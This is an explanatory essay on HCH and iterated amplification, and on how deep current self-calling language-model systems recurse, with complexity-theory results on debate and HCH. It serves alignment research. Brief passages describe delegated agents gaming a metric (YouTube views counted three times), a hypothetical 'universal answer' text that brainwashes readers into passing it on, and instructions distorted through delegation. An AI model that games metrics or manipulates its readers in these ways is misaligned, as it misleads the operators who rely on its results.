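# Deep recursion in HCH and shallow recursion in self-calling language-model systems

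## HCH, iterated amplification and programs that call a language model

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering questions. A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies in the same way, with no limit on depth. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems try to do what their operators want), first described it in January 2016. It has since served as the theoretical target of iterated amplification, his proposal for training AI systems that become more capable than people while still acting on human judgement.

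Nobody can run HCH, because it needs unlimited copies of one person. But programmers build systems with the same branching structure, in which a language model sends parts of its task to other language-model instances. Most of these systems stop after one or two levels, which matters because the argument that HCH is powerful depends on deep recursion.

### Hugh and his machine

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018) defines HCH through Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. Each answer Hugh gets is therefore that of a copy of Hugh, who could consult another copy, and so on. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), a guide to Christiano's ideas that Christiano checked and broadly endorsed, describes an infinite tree of people in boxes. Each person can break a question into parts,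 pass the parts to people in other boxes and get the answers back instantly.

Hugh's copies must answer instantly. If he had to wait for them, and they for theirs, the time he had for the top question would limit the work of the whole tree. So time stops for each person while the copies below work. The remaining choices are who the person is and how long each copy may think. Ought, a non-profit that studied how far people can split up thinking, usually allowed fifteen minutes.

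A *node* is one person or model instance handling one question in the tree. A *sub-call* is a question that a node sends to another instance, which works on it separately and returns an answer.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019) has an example that shows the parts in motion: whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Ought devised it for a slightly different scheme, in which a judge uses sub-questions to choose between the answers of rival experts, but it carries over easily to HCH, where the copies answer the sub-questions themselves. Suppose a friend puts the question to Hugh, who is no doctor, and that every copy can look things up. The tree might run like this:

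| Node | Question it receives | Answers from its sub-calls | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | Should I have laser eye surgery? I dislike glasses, but a lasting eye problem would cost me my job. | Those of A, B and C | No. For you, the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. |
| A | Which factors matter in choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses? | Those of A1 and A2 | Appearance, cost, effectiveness, risk of complications |
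| A1 | Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts on this choice discuss? | None | Appearance, cost, risk of complications |
| A2 | Which factors does the most recent clinical trial cover? | None | Effectiveness, risk of complications |
| B | How do surgery and glasses compare on appearance, cost, effectiveness and risk of complications? | None | Surgery is better for appearance and pays for itself over ten years. Both correct sight. Only surgery risks lasting harm. |
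| C | Given this comparison (Hugh copies it out), what suits someone who dislikes glasses but could not work with a lasting eye problem? | None | Glasses |

Each copy starts with what Hugh knew before the question arrived, but doesn't know what happened afterwards in other boxes. B cannot see what A returned, so Hugh has to write the four factors into B's question. A1 reads ten posts but returns only a list of three items. Only C learns about the friend's job, because Hugh mentioned it in C's question.

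### How the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway, commenting under Christiano's post, asked how the process ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by consulting the machine, a perfect copy of him given the same question will do the same. Vaniver replied that it depends on how Hugh behaves. If he forwards every question unchanged, the calls continue forever and no copy does any work, but if he answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler questions, the calls form a tree that finishes.

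Multiplication shows this most clearly. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the task is 351 × 5019, and one of the sub-questions is 300 × 5019. Hugh can ask for that product, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add the three replies to get 1,761,669. Each question is smaller than the one above it, so the splitting must end. Vaniver suggested that where the shrinking is less obvious, copies could pass down the list of questions that led to them, so that a copy could notice if it was going in a circle. Vaniver also suggested that copies could return "I didn't get anywhere" as an answer.

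Kennaway still objected that if Hugh only ever asks for smaller things, the machine gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, only faster. That is close to the aim of HCH, which is meant to reach the conclusions Hugh would reach unaided with as much time as he liked, by using a tree of copies who each think for a short while. Whether many short stretches of thinking add up to one long one is a separate question, which Ought set out to test with experiments on people.

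A harder difficulty arises when the questions do not bottom out. Write M for the machine and H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult M. The definition of HCH then says that, for every question,

M(Q) = H(Q, M).

If Hugh only asks questions smaller than the one he was given, this equation has one solution. His answers to the smallest questions do not depend on M, those answers determine his answers to the next larger questions, and so on. If he instead forwards Q unchanged and repeats the answer he gets, the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q), which every possible answer satisfies. The same happens if he answers A by asking about B, B by asking about C, and C by asking about A.

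Some of the extra solutions are undesirable. A commenter called cousin_it imagined a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same text. If every copy receives that text and passes it on, the equation holds at every node, so the definition does not rule it out. Christiano agreed that when the questions are not well-founded (that is, when chains of them can go on forever), specifying the person does not determine HCH, and anyone relying on it has to exclude the bad solutions separately.

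A finite budget guarantees that the recursion ends. In Ought's taxonomy, the top node starts with a fixed number of calls to a human worker and gives each sub-call a share of them. HCH is the limiting case, with no bound on the number of calls. With a finite budget, a worker at the bottom of the tree may have no calls left and a question that is still too hard to answer.

### Strong HCH

In the basic version, sometimes called weak HCH, each exchange is one question and one answer. Strong HCH lets copies hold longer conversations. In Ought's description, when Hugh starts a copy he gets a pointer, a short label that stands for the copy. When he sends it a message, he gets a reply and a new pointer to the copy as it is after the exchange. He can send follow-ups to the copy as it was before or after the exchange, as often as he likes, and he can include pointers in messages to other copies. In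 the surgery example, Hugh could go back to A and ask which of the four factors had the best evidence, or he could give B a pointer to A so that B could ask. Pointers can also stand for data, so a node can pass on a whole book without reading it.

Zhu describes strong HCH a little differently, with copies that talk to one another directly and share an external memory. He thinks basic HCH would struggle with problems that require a lot of accumulated knowledge, such as designing a rocket when Hugh has never learned calculus. He gives strong HCH a better chance because knowledge can build up in the shared memory while individual copies come and go, though he says he is confused about how this would work in detail.

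Zhu notes that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano by then used it to mean the strong one. Both versions are trees in which one node can call many others, and the claims about depth apply to both.

### Amplification, distillation and the depth of the tree

Amplification means making a more capable system by letting an agent delegate parts of a task to copies of itself. Distillation means training a model to directly give the answers that an amplified system gives slowly. Iterated amplification alternates the two, so each round starts from the model trained in the previous round.

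People usually say that *n* rounds approximate a tree of depth *n*, and a short induction shows why. Let T₀ be Hugh working alone, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Hugh with assistants who each answer as Tₙ would, so that Tₙ is a consultation tree with *n* levels below Hugh. The induction starts with a model A₀ that imitates Hugh alone.

1. In the first round, Hugh answers questions with several copies of A₀ helping him. If A₀ is a good imitation, the team answers as T₁ would. The trainers then train a new model, A₁, on the team's answers.
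2. In the second round, Hugh works with several copies of A₁. Each of them answers like a tree one level deep, so the team answers like a tree two levels deep, and A₂ learns from that.
3. In general, if Aₙ₋₁ answers as Tₙ₋₁ would, then Hugh with copies of Aₙ₋₁ answers as Tₙ would, and training passes that on to Aₙ.

No round of iterated amplification builds the whole tree. In a 2018 talk on its Factored Cognition project, Ought drew each node with two assistants. A full tree of this kind has 2,047 nodes by depth ten, but each round uses a team of only three, so it takes less work than building the tree.

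The induction works only if distillation loses nothing, which no one expects. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward and one step back, because the new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the amplified team that trained it. If so, ten rounds add less than ten levels of recursion, and how much less is an empirical question. Ought thought in 2018 that faithful distillation in rich domains would require machine learning well beyond what existed then, and that even so it would almost certainly fail in some domains.

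The correspondence also applies only to answers. A distilled model does not contain a tree of Hughs, and Zhu calls the belief that it does a very common misunderstanding. In Zhu's account, the models are general learners whose internal workings need not resemble HCH, and the closest thing to HCH in the process is the team that forms during amplification.

Rounds of training measure depth only for methods that try to approximate HCH, where amplification means delegating to copies in a branching tree. If the agent may put just one question to one copy in each round, repeated rounds approximate a line of consultations. If a round strengthens the agent in some other way, such as by giving it more facts, there are no copies to count and "depth" has no clear meaning. Ought's taxonomy includes a method of this sort called iteration, in which the same problem goes to a series of workers and each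 leaves notes for the next. This can produce a lot of thinking without a tree.

### Capability and faithfulness

People who take HCH seriously claim that it could be extremely capable and that its answers would stay faithful to the judgement of the person it copies. Christiano combined these claims when he offered HCH as the best way he knew to precisely define a person's "enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems.

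The argument for capability is that a large enough tree can do the work of any organisation. Zhu argues that a tree can stand in for one person thinking for a long time, so it can also stand in for a team of such people, then a team of teams, and eventually an economy the size of the United States'. The weak point is the first step, from many short thinkers to one long one. Zhu supports it by arguing that hard insights are chains of easier ones, and with a calculation in which a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic proves Fermat's last theorem in two billion years. The calculation assumes, without any measurement, that at each stage a slightly weaker mind can do in a hundred years what a slightly stronger one does in one.

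Christiano was once asked what an HCH tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten sub-calls. He put it in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", provided the copies could use pointers, and said that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, or three million years of labour. The questioner was doubtful because one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus, so it is hard to see what any one copy would be doing.

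Versions of HCH that can be run are also limited in capability. Christiano defined several, including one in which an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. None can be more capable than its underlying algorithm, and he guessed that the prediction-based version would be less capable.

The argument for faithfulness is that the person would endorse every step. If a tree of Hughs produced a terrible answer, Ought reasoned, each move leading to it would have to seem sensible to Hugh. Ought called this a better starting point than the usual training methods, but "far from a guarantee". Zhu gives an example of how it could go wrong without any agent intending harm. An operator wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of agents sensibly proposes raising the number of views, and another, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises it by counting every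 view three times.

Zhu also accepts that an instruction passed through a hundred layers of well-meaning delegation would probably arrive badly distorted. Christiano's answer is to aim for what he calls corrigibility, which here means being cautious about whether one is really helping and going back to ask when unsure. He believes that agents with some of this caution will want more of it, so it should grow from round to round. This is an intuition, and by Zhu's account Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole programme if it were wrong.

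The two claims are in tension because the tree becomes safer but less capable as Hugh grows more cautious about which questions he accepts and which answers he trusts. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could make the tree both safe and capable.

### Programs that call a language model

A self-calling system is a program in which a language model can start further language-model calls on parts of its task. The model writes a smaller request, and the program passes it to a second instance, which sees little besides that request and returns an answer for the first instance to use. In one design, the recursive language model, the program stores the prompt as a variable and the model writes code that can call models on pieces of it. In HCH terms, each instance is a node, each smaller request is a sub-call, and a language model takes Hugh's place. If the second instance cannot make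 calls of its own, the system has the form of T₁, a single step of amplification with no distillation after it. If the second instance can make calls but the instances it calls cannot, the system has the form of T₂.

That makes these programs the nearest thing to HCH that anyone can run and measure, but if they stop after one or two levels, their results can be explained in more than one way. A gain at the first level could continue with more levels, or it could equally come from something that further levels wouldn't improve, such as cutting a long document into pieces short enough to read properly. A loss at the second level could mean that thinking gets worse when it is split up and passed along, or only that today's models are poor at writing questions for one another, which training might fix.

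## How recursion depth is counted and how deep current systems go

A program's recursion depth depends on what counts as a level, and researchers start counting in different places. The number in a program's settings is only an upper limit, which a given run may never reach. The recursive language model (RLM) is a good example for counting levels because *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the full algorithm and reports runs at four depth limits.

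### How a recursive language model works

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, and for GPT-5, the main model in their experiments, it was 272,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Zhang and colleagues wanted a model to handle prompts many times longer than that. Their solution is to keep the prompt out of the window and have the model work on it through code:

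1. The program opens a Python session and stores the prompt there as a variable. It also adds a function that sends a new prompt to another instance.
2. The program gives the top-level model, the root, some basic facts about the variable: how long it is, how it starts and how to get at its parts. The root does not see the prompt itself.
3. The root writes code. The code can print part of the prompt, search it, cut it into pieces or call the function on any piece, including inside a loop.
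4. The session runs the code and keeps any variables that the code creates.
5. The program adds the code to the root's history, along with a short description of whatever the code printed, such as its length and opening words.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the code sets a variable called Final. The program returns the contents of that variable as the answer.

In one example run, GPT-5 had to identify the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The prompt contained 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about thirty times what fits in GPT-5's context window. GPT-5 first wrote a keyword search using words from the question and its own guesses about the stew and the town. The search found a promising article. GPT-5 sent the article to a sub-call, which returned a name. GPT-5 then made two more sub-calls to check the details and returned the right answer.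 The root call read some snippets and the three short replies, and most of the 8.3 million tokens never entered its context.

The root can run for many turns because each turn adds so little to its history. If the window holds *K* tokens and each turn adds at most *c*, about *K*/*c* turns fit. With a 272,000-token window and 4,000 tokens per turn, that is 68 turns, each of which can start any number of sub-calls.

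Other programs also combine sub-calls with code, so Zhang and colleagues describe a flawed version to show how theirs differs. The flawed version puts the prompt directly into the context window, so it has to summarise once the window fills up. The model has to write out the final answer itself, so the answer can't be longer than the window. The model also has to write each sub-call as a separate action instead of calling a function from inside its code, which limits how wide the tree of calls can get. With a few lines of code, an RLM can start a sub-call for every line of a long file, or for every pair of lines, while a model that has to write out each request will only manage a few.

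### What each depth limit allows

From the outside, an RLM looks like an ordinary language model, since it takes in text and returns text. One RLM can therefore call another, and as Zhang and colleagues write the algorithm, this can go on without limit. They impose a limit when they run it:

- At limit 0, the root has the Python session but can't make sub-calls.
- At limit 1, the root can make sub-calls, but they go to plain language models that answer in one go and have no session of their own.
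- From limit 2, sub-calls can go to further RLMs, each with its own session, loop and sub-calls.

When the depth limit is 2 or more, the root has two functions. One sends a question to a plain model, and the instructions recommend it for simple tasks such as summarising a passage. The other starts a full RLM on a piece of the text, for tasks that need to be split up further or take several steps. If a node at the lowest permitted level tries to start an RLM, the program calls a plain model instead.

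The recursion limit doesn't show how deep a run went. If the root uses only the plain function, the realised depth is 1 whether the limit is 1 or 3. Zhang and colleagues list their main scores by limit, and scores at two limits could be about the same because the models rarely used the extra level. Anyone running the code can check this with its optional logger, which saves every turn and sub-call.

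Raising the limit from 1 to 2 also changes two things at once. The tree can grow by a level, and the nodes just below the root can write and run code, which the plain models at limit 1 could not do. Either could cause a change in the score. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors for Qwen3-Coder's worse average results at higher limits, but trouble writing code is weak evidence about whether another level of delegation is useful in itself. A cleaner test, which none of the four limits provides, would give the sub-calls a Python session but no sub-calls of their own.

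Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, start counting depth at 1 rather than 0. In their recursive model, a context can make a call, which pauses it and opens a fresh context containing only the subtask. When the subtask is finished, the program discards the fresh context and adds only its answer to the paused one. A fresh context can also make calls, so the paused contexts and the running one form a stack. Depth is the greatest height the stack reaches, including the top-level context. A run without calls therefore has depth 1, and a run with one level of sub-calls has depth 2. These depths are one higher than in the numbering that Zhang and colleagues use.

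| Depth limit | What the root can call | Depth as Yang and colleagues define it | Nodes in a full tree with ten sub-calls per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Plain models | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | RLMs that can call plain models | 3 | 111 |
| 3 | RLMs that can call RLMs that can call plain models | 4 | 1,111 |

Yang and colleagues don't always follow their own definition of depth. In their introduction and related-work section, "depth 1" means one level of sub-calls, but their theorem for depth 1 covers ordinary models that make no calls. A system with one level of sub-calls falls under their theorem for constant depth.

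They also have a more general definition for systems in which a program controls several models and tools. It defines depth as the number of nested runs of the controlling program, not counting calls to plain models. By this definition, an RLM at limit 1 has depth 1, because its sub-calls go to plain models, and an RLM at limit 2 has depth 2. The numbers below follow Zhang and colleagues, for whom depth 0 means no sub-calls.

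### Depth, branching and turns

The branching factor, *b*, is the number of sub-calls that one node makes. If every node above the bottom level makes *b* sub-calls and the tree has depth *d*, there is one node at the top, *b* below it, *b*² below those, and so on. The total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

Multiplying both sides by *b* gives

bN = b + b² + … + b^(d+1).

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except the two ends, so (b − 1)N = b^(d+1) − 1, and

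N = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

For *b* = 10, this is 99/9 = 11 nodes when *d* = 1 and 999/9 = 111 when *d* = 2. The formula doesn't work for *b* = 1, where the tree is a line of *d* + 1 nodes.

The ten-level tree that someone once asked Christiano about has 1.1 billion nodes if the person at the top counts as a level. If there are ten levels below that person, the one extra level raises the total to 11.1 billion.

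Most nodes are at the bottom of the tree. With ten sub-calls per node and a depth of 2, 100 of the 111 nodes are there, and each is a single call to a plain model. The other 11 are RLMs, which run in a loop and call their model once per turn. If each takes five turns, the run makes 55 + 100 = 155 model calls. At depth 1, it would make 5 + 10 = 15.

Real trees are much less regular than this. Zhang and colleagues observed that GPT-5 made on the order of ten sub-calls on a simple task, while Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. They added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions because without it the model tried to use a sub-call for everything. Even with the warning, it sometimes made too many. On a task that asked which of two categories was more common among 3,182 trivia questions, it wrote a function that classified each question with a separate sub-call. Applied to the whole list, this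 function would produce a tree with 3,183 nodes and a depth of 1. A full tree with ten sub-calls per node and a depth of 3 has about a third as many nodes. The number of sub-calls in a run is therefore a poor guide to its depth.

The number of turns is also separate from recursion depth. In another run with Qwen3-Coder, the task was to sort nearly 800 questions into categories and list all the pairs of users who met a condition. The model sent the questions to sub-calls in batches of 100 and built the list of pairs in code. Instead of returning the list, it then repeated the whole process several times and finally wrote out a different, wrong answer. The run took about eleven steps and many sub-calls, all at depth 1.

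Turns can also do some of the work one might expect depth to do. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another, with hints about how to split the problems up. The hints told the root to do the following:

1. Ask a sub-call to list the parts of the problem and what each part depends on.
2. Send every part that is ready to a sub-call of its own.
3. Check the answers and copy them into the questions that depend on them.
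4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every part has an answer.

A problem with twenty sequential steps would need about twenty rounds of this, but the depth would still be 1 because each sub-call returns to the root before the next one starts. However, the root has to know the plan for the whole problem and manage every step. In a deep tree, the root could delegate a large part of the problem without knowing how the node below would split it. HCH depends on this kind of delegation when a problem is too big for any one person to plan.

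### Which model runs at each level

In HCH, every node is the same person. Zhang and colleagues instead used GPT-5 as the root and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls in their main experiments, which they found to be a good balance between capability and cost. The system therefore didn't strictly call itself. If the root does better with sub-calls, it does so with helpers weaker than itself, which is arguably more impressive than improving with the help of equals. However, a disappointing result might only mean that GPT-5-mini wasn't good enough.

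This matters more at limits 2 and 3, where a node below the root can run its own Python session and make its own sub-calls. According to the heading over the GPT-5 results, which covers the runs at every limit, RLM sub-calls went to GPT-5-mini. This probably means that GPT-5 worked only at the root and GPT-5-mini ran every level below it, including the nodes that had to plan and split up work. If so, the runs at limits 2 and 3 test whether GPT-5-mini can manage a subtree, rather than whether GPT-5 benefits from consulting copies of itself at greater depth.

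The Qwen3-Coder results list no smaller model for the sub-calls, so they look closer to real self-calling. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to act as an RLM. They used Qwen3-Coder as the root and the much smaller Qwen3-8B for sub-calls, then trained the small model on records of what the root did. They reasoned that a good sub-call model is much like a good general-purpose model, and that managing the session and deciding when to make calls is the harder skill to learn. That is plausible at depth 1, where the sub-calls only have to answer questions, but at depth 2 and beyond some sub-calls also need the root's skills.

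Yang and colleagues' recursive model is closer to HCH in this respect because one generator handles every context. They note that the design doesn't require a single generator, and that a system could use large models for hard subtasks and small ones for routine work.

### How deep current systems go

According to its documentation, *Using the RLM Client*, the RLM code has a default depth limit of 1. In May 2026, the page listed a setting for greater depth, with a note that only a value of 1 worked. At that value, sub-calls go to plain models, which can't make sub-calls of their own. The page also listed a default limit of 30 turns, after which the program forces a final answer.

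That note may be out of date. By June 2026 the project's README, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, described separate functions for plain calls and for sub-calls to further RLMs, which a limit of 2 or more requires. The code's maintainers also wrote the paper, and their experiments went up to a limit of 3, though they still assume a depth of 1 unless they state otherwise.

Other people have written their own versions, including a small program called *recursive language model*, whose documentation gives defaults of ten turns and a maximum depth of 2. Sub-calls can make one further level of calls if the program counts from zero, as the RLM code does, but not if it counts the root as a level, as Yang and colleagues do. Two programs with the same maximum depth setting may therefore allow call trees of different depths.

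Recursion depth varies more among research systems. Zhang and colleagues mention THREAD, ReDel and Context Folding as earlier designs in which the model chooses when to make sub-calls. Yang and colleagues class Context Folding and RLMs as methods that support only shallow recursion. This is now too strong for RLMs, whose code can go deeper than the default depth of 1. But even a limit of 3 is a fixed depth, which is what matters for Yang and colleagues' theory. They don't class THREAD as shallow, but criticize it for prompting an existing model to work recursively without training it to do so.

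Zhang and colleagues also compare RLMs with coding agents, which are programs that let a model read, write and run code. They say the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start sub-agents, but the width of its recursion is limited because it has to write out each request, so it can't start thousands of sub-agents from a loop as an RLM can.

The deepest system here is the one Yang and colleagues built themselves. They trained a small, three-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles in which it must decide whether any assignment of true and false values to a set of variables meets every condition. The model picks a value for one variable and opens a new context for the simpler puzzle that remains. If that fails, it tries the opposite value. Each level settles one more variable, and the training puzzles had up to 15 variables, so the calls could go 15 deep. The branching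 factor is at most 2, so a full tree of that depth would have 65,535 nodes, but the search drops a branch as soon as it finds a contradiction.

Yang and colleagues limit the number of steps in a run of this system, not the recursion depth, much as Ought gave the top node of a tree a fixed budget of calls. The system shows that deep self-calling is feasible when every split follows the same simple rule and the model has learned that rule from examples. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended questions, where the model has to work out for itself how to split the problem.

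Yang and colleagues write that "many" earlier methods are shallow, and the RLM code starts with a single level of sub-calls. This is reasonable evidence that shallow recursion is common, but it is not enough to show that most systems are shallow, particularly among commercial coding agents, whose makers can change what a sub-agent is allowed to do between versions.

### Models that loop over their own layers

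Some researchers use "recursive language model" for a different kind of system. A language model normally passes text through a long series of layers, each with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A depth-recurrent model has only a small stack of layers and passes its internal representation through that stack several times. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) studies depth-recurrent models and calls them "Recursive Language Models" in its subtitle, the same name that Zhang and colleagues use.

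In these models, depth means the number of passes. The same parameters can run for two passes or thirty-two. The passes happen inside a single instance before it produces the next token, so there is no sub-call, separate context or answer for another node to read. A depth-recurrent model could also be a node in an RLM. It would then have both kinds of depth, and either could change without the other.

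Dau and colleagues ran into a measurement problem that also affects self-calling systems. Researchers usually measure how much a model gains from its depth by stopping it after fewer passes and seeing how much worse it gets. Dau and colleagues found that this changes several things at once. In one model, nearly half of the apparent gain came from the number of times the layers ran, even when the later runs only repeated the same pass. They separated the causes by making the model repeat a pass while keeping the total number of passes the same. The equivalent for an RLM would be to add a level to the tree while holding fixed which model answers, whether it can run code and how many calls it makes.

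## Why HCH's claimed power depends on depth

The claim that HCH is powerful has a precise version in computational complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used this theory in *AI safety via debate* to ask what a judge of modest ability could settle by listening to two much stronger debaters. Two years later, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked a similar question about HCH. Christiano's post defining HCH contains no complexity result. The complexity results are about algorithms, so they don't test his guess that ten levels of people could get from no calculus to general relativity.

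### P, PSPACE and EXP

Let n be the length of a question in characters. Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions, and they count an algorithm as efficient if the number of steps it takes is at most polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. An exponential bound such as 2^n grows far faster. For a question of 100 characters, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

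- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a road map has a route between two towns.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.

Everything in P is also in PSPACE, because an algorithm can't fill more memory than it has time to write to. Everything in PSPACE is also in EXP, because a computer with m bits of memory has only about 2^m states. If it ever returns to a state, it will loop forever, so any run that ends must end within about 2^m steps.

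In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson notes that theorists believe these classes are all different but have proved only that P differs from EXP. If one tree can solve everything in PSPACE and another only problems in P, the first is more powerful only if P and PSPACE differ.

### Hugh as an algorithm

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger replaces Hugh with an algorithm that can solve anything in P and nothing beyond it. The algorithm can consult a model that has learned to answer exactly as the algorithm would. The following version makes the limits on each node explicit:

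- Every node runs the same algorithm and never makes a mistake.
- A node stops after at most T steps, where T is polynomial in the length of the question at the top of the tree. It therefore can't read or write a message longer than T characters, and it can't make more than T sub-calls.
- Waiting for an answer takes no time, as in HCH.

What the tree can solve then depends only on how deep it may go.

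### Constant depth stays in P

Suppose the depth limit is a fixed number d, which stays the same however long the question is. Each node makes at most T sub-calls, so the bottom level has at most T^d nodes, and no level above it has more. There are d + 1 levels, so the tree has at most (d + 1)T^d nodes. Each works for at most T steps, which puts the total work at no more than

(d + 1)T^(d+1).

If T = n^k, the total is (d + 1)n^(k(d+1)). Since d and k don't depend on n, this is polynomial in n, so a single computer could work through the entire tree in polynomial time. A tree of constant depth can therefore solve only problems in P.

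A shallow tree can still be very useful. If T = n² and the question has 100 characters, a node working alone gets 10,000 steps, while a tree of depth 3 gets up to 4 × 10^16. Complexity theory ignores this difference because both numbers are powers of n. It also ignores that a tree can do much of its work in parallel.

Even if the depth grows with the question's length n, HCH may still not be able to solve problems outside P. If every node makes two sub-calls and the depth is log₂ n, the tree has only 2n − 1 nodes.

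### Polynomial depth reaches PSPACE

If the depth limit D grows as a polynomial in n, the tree can become exponentially large. With two sub-calls per node and a depth of n, it has 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes, too many to work through in polynomial time. But a computer can evaluate the tree one branch at a time, following the calls down to the bottom, passing the answer up and erasing each finished node before moving on to the next. It only has to store the nodes on the path from the top of the tree to the current node. That is at most D + 1 nodes with at most T characters of notes each, or (D + 1)T characters in total, which is polynomial. Every problem the tree can solve is therefore in PSPACE.

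The tree can also solve every problem in PSPACE. To prove this, it is enough to show that it can solve quantified Boolean formulas, because theorists have shown how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as one of these formulas in polynomial time. Here is a formula with three variables, each of which is either true or false:

∃x ∀y ∃z [(x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z)]

The question is whether there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, some value of z meets three conditions: (1) at least one of x and y is true, (2) at least one of y and z is true, and (3) y and z are not both true.

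The root makes two sub-calls, one with x set to true and one with x set to false. Each of those nodes makes two sub-calls for the values of y, and each node below them makes two for the values of z. The eight nodes at the bottom have a value for every variable, so they only check the conditions and return the result. A node that tried both values of x or z returns "true" if at least one of its sub-calls did, and a node that tried both values of y returns "true" only if both did.

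| x | y | Bottom node with z true | Bottom node with z false | Answer for this x and y | Answer for this x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | Fails condition 3 | Meets all three | True | True |
| true | false | Meets all three | Fails condition 2 | True | True |
| false | true | Fails condition 3 | Meets all three | True | False |
| false | false | Fails condition 1 | Fails conditions 1 and 2 | False | False |

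The root gets "true" for x = true and "false" for x = false, so the formula is true. The tree has depth 3 and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 nodes in total, but a computer that evaluates one branch at a time never has to store more than four of them at once.

Each node does only simple work, but the tree for a formula with 100 variables has a depth of 100 and about 2.5 × 10^30 nodes. A computer that handled a billion nodes per second would take about 80 trillion years to process them all. HCH avoids this delay because its definition assumes that waiting takes no time.

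Irving and colleagues used the same kind of formula to show that debate can reach PSPACE. In the example, Alice claims the formula is true and chooses x and z, while her opponent, Bob, chooses y. Alice sets x to true, Bob sets y to false, Alice sets z to true, and the judge checks three conditions. Alice can win whatever Bob does, because the formula is true. The judge sees one path through the tree instead of all 15 nodes, and relies on both debaters to choose the path well.

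"AI Safety via Debate" links amplification to recursion depth through the complexity class PSPACE, which has two equivalent definitions. PSPACE is the class of problems that competitive games of polynomial length can settle, which matches debate, and also the class that recursion of polynomial depth can compute, which matches amplification. The paper therefore suggests that the two methods should have similar capabilities in theory, though it gives a formal proof only for debate.

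Debate and amplification differ when they are shallow. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,000 holiday destinations but can only compare two at a time. A debate needs two statements, because if Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob wins by naming a better one. An amplification tree has to run a knockout tournament, which takes ten levels because 2^10 is 1,024. The difference would disappear if one node had time to make all 999 comparisons.

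*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem a debate can decide, the number of queries the judge makes need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. HCH has no comparable shortcut, because every node in the tree has to do its own work.

### Unlimited depth reaches EXP

Without a depth limit, everything the tree solves is in EXP, assuming every chain of questions eventually ends. A question has at most T characters, so if nodes write in zeros and ones, there are fewer than 2^(T+1) possible questions. Every node runs the same algorithm, so the same question always gets the same answer. A computer could work out each answer once, store it in a table and look it up afterwards, which would take at most exponential time. If some chain of questions never ends, the definition of HCH may not settle the answer.

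Hubinger's follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), proves that the tree can solve every problem in EXP. In the proof, the nodes simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any algorithm. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits on one cell, and an internal state. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and fixed rules determine what it writes there, which state it enters and whether the head moves.

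A machine that runs for exponentially many steps can fill exponentially many cells, so no node could read the whole tape. Hugh therefore never asks for it. He asks about one small part of the machine at one moment, for instance which symbol is in cell 40 after step 1,000,000. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for language models, and in their version the node that gets this question would work like this:

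1. It asks where the head was after step 999,999.
2. If the head was on some other cell, cell 40 hasn't changed, so the node asks which symbol was in cell 40 after step 999,999 and returns the answer.
3. If the head was on cell 40, the node asks for the machine's state and the symbol under the head after step 999,999. It then applies the rules and returns the symbol that the machine wrote.

Each of these questions leads to others about earlier steps, until a node gets a question about step 0 and reads the answer off the original input. The number 1,000,000 has only seven digits, so the questions stay short even though the chain of calls is a million levels deep. In general, a step number as large as 2^m takes about m binary digits to write, so questions of polynomial length can refer to any of exponentially many steps, but the tree that answers them may be exponentially deep.

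Hubinger's version numbers tape cells relative to the head. Taken literally, it starts with an empty tape, so the machine would never read its input. Having the nodes read the input at step 0 fixes this.

In strong HCH, copies can also pass pointers to text of any length, which removes the limit on the number of different questions. In Hubinger's proof, the nodes store a Turing machine's tape as a linked list and pass a pointer to the head's position. Each node follows or changes a few links and calls the next node. Such a tree can simulate any Turing machine that eventually halts, so it can solve every problem that any algorithm can solve, whatever the time and memory required.

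### Language models with a limited context

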